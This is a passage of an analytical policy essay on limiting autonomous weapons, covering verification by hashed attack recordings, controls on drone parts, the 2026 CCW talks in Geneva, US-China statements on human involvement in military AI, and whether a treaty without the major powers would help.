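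Software is close to the worst case for the trade-off between verifying a limit and protecting military secrets. A drone that needs a pilot to choose its target can look identical to one that does not. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine the code, which would also reveal what the drone mistakes for a tank, how it copes with jamming and which kinds of camouflage fool it. That information would be very useful to a rival trying to defeat the drone. Yet the inspection would provide little assurance, because the owner could load different software an hour after the inspectors left.

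In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe widened the argument by asking how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspection has to be more intrusive when the uses look alike, and intrusive inspection exposes many other secrets when the technology is everywhere. Both problems apply to AI for recognising objects, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is built into so many other systems.

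However, low-end weapons can tolerate weaker inspection than high-end ones, because cheating gains less. Roughly,

cheater's head start = time until others notice + time they need to catch up

Cheating on an agreement gives a country a shorter lead if rivals can copy the weapon quickly. Suppose rivals take a year to notice a violation. If they then need twelve years to match a secret fighter, as China did with the F-22, the cheater is ahead for thirteen years. If the secret weapon is a simple drone that they can copy in a year, the cheater is ahead for two. The lead is this short only if rivals can also build the copies quickly. A secret stock of a million drones would be much more dangerous than a secret design. Rivals might also prepare for cheating by keeping their own autonomous software ready. The agreement would then stop them from fielding the weapon but not from being the first to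 develop it.

### Proof that a person decided

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who work on arms control, suggested a way around some of this in a 2013 working paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They would leave the weapon's code secret and ask the state to prove afterwards that a person had decided to attack.

For each attack, the state would record what the operator saw and did. It would keep the recording but give an international body the recording's hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash, so handing over the hash wouldn't reveal what the recording shows. But changing even one frame would produce a different hash. If inspectors later asked about an attack, the state would have to produce a recording that matched the hash it had submitted.

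Inspectors would not need to see many recordings. If a fraction *f* of the recorded attacks lacked a proper human decision and inspectors checked *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of attacks were in breach, inspectors who checked 300 attacks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, whether the army had carried out ten thousand attacks or a million. If only 0.1% were in breach, their chance would fall to 26%, and they would need to check about 3,000 attacks to raise it back to 95%.

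The calculation assumes that the state records every attack. A state that let a drone choose its own victims could file no record, so inspectors would also have to reconstruct attacks from wreckage and witness accounts, which is very difficult at a front line where thousands of drones explode each day. A recording also cannot show that the operator thought about the decision, since someone who approves a hundred targets a second apart still produces a hundred valid records. The scheme also does nothing about armed groups, which would keep no records.

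It might work better in peacetime operations and small wars, where attacks are few and investigators can reach the site. It also suits the guidance modules now common in Ukraine, because the ground station can record the pilot's choice of target even though the drone destroys itself.

### Controls on drones and parts

In a 2022 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Russell put more of the burden on hardware and industry. He wanted designers of remotely piloted weapons to make them hard to turn into autonomous ones by changing only the software, for example by keeping the firing circuit physically separate from the onboard computer. He also wanted measures to stop anyone from converting civilian drones into weapons on a large scale.

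A separate firing circuit would help with weapons that factories build under a treaty, but a workshop that builds its own drone can leave the circuit out, and a drone that kills by flying into its target needs only a detonator that goes off on impact. It is also hard to prevent the misuse of civilian drones. A maker can program a drone not to fly near airports, but hackers have long sold ways around such restrictions, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DJI replaced its automatic no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. A drone built to carry parcels or spray crops can also carry a bomb as heavy as its usual load.

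Part of the idea could still work because it focuses on large scale. Nobody can stop a person from arming one drone, but an order for 10,000 identical motors is hard to hide. If sellers had to identify their large customers, as banks do, they could report such orders. This would do little to stop a lone attacker, but it might do a good deal to stop a group from assembling the kind of swarm Russell fears most. Explosives and detonators are also good targets for regulation because most countries already control them.

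Much would depend on China, whose companies dominate the market for commercial drones. In 2023 it restricted exports of some drones and parts and banned exports of any civilian drone for military use. Chinese electronics still reach both sides in Ukraine, so either enforcement is weak or middlemen are good at hiding the buyer. If China were determined to slow the spread of low-end weapons, it could probably do more than most treaties would. But that would give it leverage over every army that needs the parts, and the Pentagon is already paying American factories to avoid that dependence. As more countries build their own supply chains, there will be more sellers to monitor.

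### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW has 128 member states, and any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be law. The Netherlands chaired the work and kept revising a draft. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to negotiate from, and a year later more than 70 supported negotiating from it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

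The American position, by contrast, had hardened over the previous six months, according to a senior diplomat quoted in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The United States wanted something closer to guidelines, arguing that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons. Russia, India and Turkey supported that view, and diplomats said the United States had formally approached at least six other governments to win them over.

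In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of talks a year for two years, with a draft in 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that on 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations. Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Israel and the United States voted against.

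In 2023 the United States voted for an earlier resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed 164 to 5 with China abstaining, Breaking Defense reported at the time. That resolution asked for much less than negotiations, so the two votes are not exactly comparable, but they fit the diplomat's account of a harder American line.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran past its scheduled last day into early Saturday the 21st. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol".

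On Friday the chair's text called for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions overnight. By about 2 a.m. the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer said that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

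The expert group therefore has until 2028 to develop an instrument, and will decide only at the end whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. JURIST reports that Russia raised procedural objections, argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and pointed to its earlier paper that asked for humanitarian concerns to be balanced against states' defence interests. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel as a third important opponent.

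Deliberately attacking civilians is already a crime, whether with a rifle or a drone, which partly supports the claim that existing law is enough. But existing law requires commanders to achieve certain results, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians, without specifying how much a person must know or do before a machine fires. It also does nothing to stop the weapons from spreading, because it mainly governs how armed forces use them.

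Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, was more positive about the outcome, calling it a "significant achievement" while accepting that people might see the glass as half full or half empty, ABC News reported. The new mandate does go further than the 2023 one, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. The new one is to elaborate the instrument itself, and it sets a date. But Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026, and the United States and Russia can still reject whatever the experts produce. The CCW has not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

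### What Trump and Xi said

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the delegates in Geneva were still arguing. The next day, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said on television that the two presidents had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent considered this one of the main achievements of the trip.

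China's official account is vaguer and does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that Trump told reporters some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and calls Bessent's version "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

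Neither government has published a definition of a major military action or of human involvement. Human involvement could mean approving every target, or only ordering a thousand drones to take off. A single FPV drone attack is presumably not a major action, so the promise may not cover low-end weapons. Breaking Defense reports that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it operates without any human oversight and nobody can switch it off. Under that definition, China can support a ban on autonomous weapons while giving up almost nothing.

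Two years earlier, the same two countries had made a more definite commitment. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this on record, the White House in a statement and China in its official summary, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. That promise also had no means of verification.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. This agreement would not make either side build fewer drones, but it may prove more useful than the exchange in Shenzhen. If a drone attacks a foreign ship because its software fails, a quick and credible explanation could prevent retaliation.

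In the same interview, Bessent said that American AI companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this and the agreement on military decisions. He was probably right, because a promise to involve a human in those decisions still lets both countries compete over everything else.

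### Which measures would weaken the incentive to pioneer

A limit can protect civilians without making governments less eager for a technological lead. For example, if governments obeyed a rule that a person must approve each attack, machines would kill fewer people by mistake, but each power would still want the best sensors, the fastest drones and autonomous software in reserve.

| Measure | Effect on the incentive to pioneer | Main weakness |
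|---|---|---|
| Cap on high-end systems | Reduces it, since a rival has less chance of a long lead | Major powers want these weapons most |
| Human approval of attacks | Hardly any | Either side can drop the rule in a war |
| Ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people | Reduces it for those weapons only | The same software can recognise trucks and people |
| Supply controls | Mixed | Many of the parts are on general sale |
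| Shared defences | Reduces it, if the defences work | Sharing may show a rival how to defeat them |

In the payoff model of two powers, supply controls would reduce the powers' fear of armed groups but widen the range of conditions under which their rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma. With the original numbers, the powers were in a prisoner's dilemma for an acceleration of between 0.25 and 1.75 years. Suppose supply controls keep half of the weapons away from armed groups, which halves both the value of knowing how to stop the weapon and the harm from each year of acceleration. The two powers then never prefer a world in which both pioneer. But the prisoner's dilemma now extends up to 2.75 years, because spread does less harm and the powers have less reason to avoid causing it.

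Sharing defensive technology works better in the model. If a joint programme gives both powers the defensive know-how, whether or not they pioneer, and does not itself speed up the spread, neither needs to build the weapon to learn how to stop it. The prisoner's dilemma then disappears when the acceleration is one year. When it is two years, a power needs to be only 50% sure that its rival will abstain, compared with 88% without the programme. Sharing removes the part of the incentive that comes from cheapness, but each power still wants a lead over the other.

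A convention on AI weapons could allow a few test models for work on defences. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sets a precedent by letting each member keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection. It also gives members a right to exchange protective equipment and information.

How much rivals would share depends on the defence. Software repairs, shelters, methods for detecting small drones and advice for police are fairly safe to exchange. The design of an interceptor that catches jet-powered drones is riskier to share, because Russia could use it to build a drone that escapes the interceptor. Sharing is much easier among allies, as when the United States asked Ukraine for help with interceptors, but allies were unlikely to race each other anyway.

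### A treaty without the main powers

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, in a forum where no state has a veto, and Løvold thinks they now have to. The UN General Assembly can start negotiations by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating one.

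The best argument for going ahead is that rules can affect countries that never accept them. The United States did not join the Ottawa treaty, but for many years it exported no anti-personnel mines and used almost none. A treaty would also require its members to outlaw making and selling the banned weapons, and those laws would apply to companies, banks and citizens, some of whom might otherwise supply an armed group. It could set up an inspection body and try out methods such as Gubrud and Altmann's on members that have little to hide. A text would also be ready if the United States or Russia later decided to join.

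But a treaty without the main powers would leave the competition between them unchanged. A promise by New Zealand would not reassure an American planner who worries about Chinese drone swarms. None of the seven countries that proposed negotiations is a leading maker of military drones. Four of the leading makers, Russia, Israel, Turkey and the United States, oppose binding rules. In the model's terms, the treaty would not make either power more confident that its rival will abstain, and it might barely reduce the acceleration.

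Members may also leave when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the Ottawa treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which had never given up mines, and they thought they might need mines to stop a Russian invasion. Autonomous weapons could be at least as useful to them, so they would probably refuse to join a treaty that banned all such weapons, or later leave it.

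A narrower treaty might keep members such as Poland, which could accept a ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people and still defend itself with mines, piloted drones and interceptors that attack other machines. Such a treaty would be worth having even if the major powers did not join, mainly because it would make the trade in these weapons illegal in many countries before armed groups could buy them. The major powers would go on competing over swarms and uncrewed jets.
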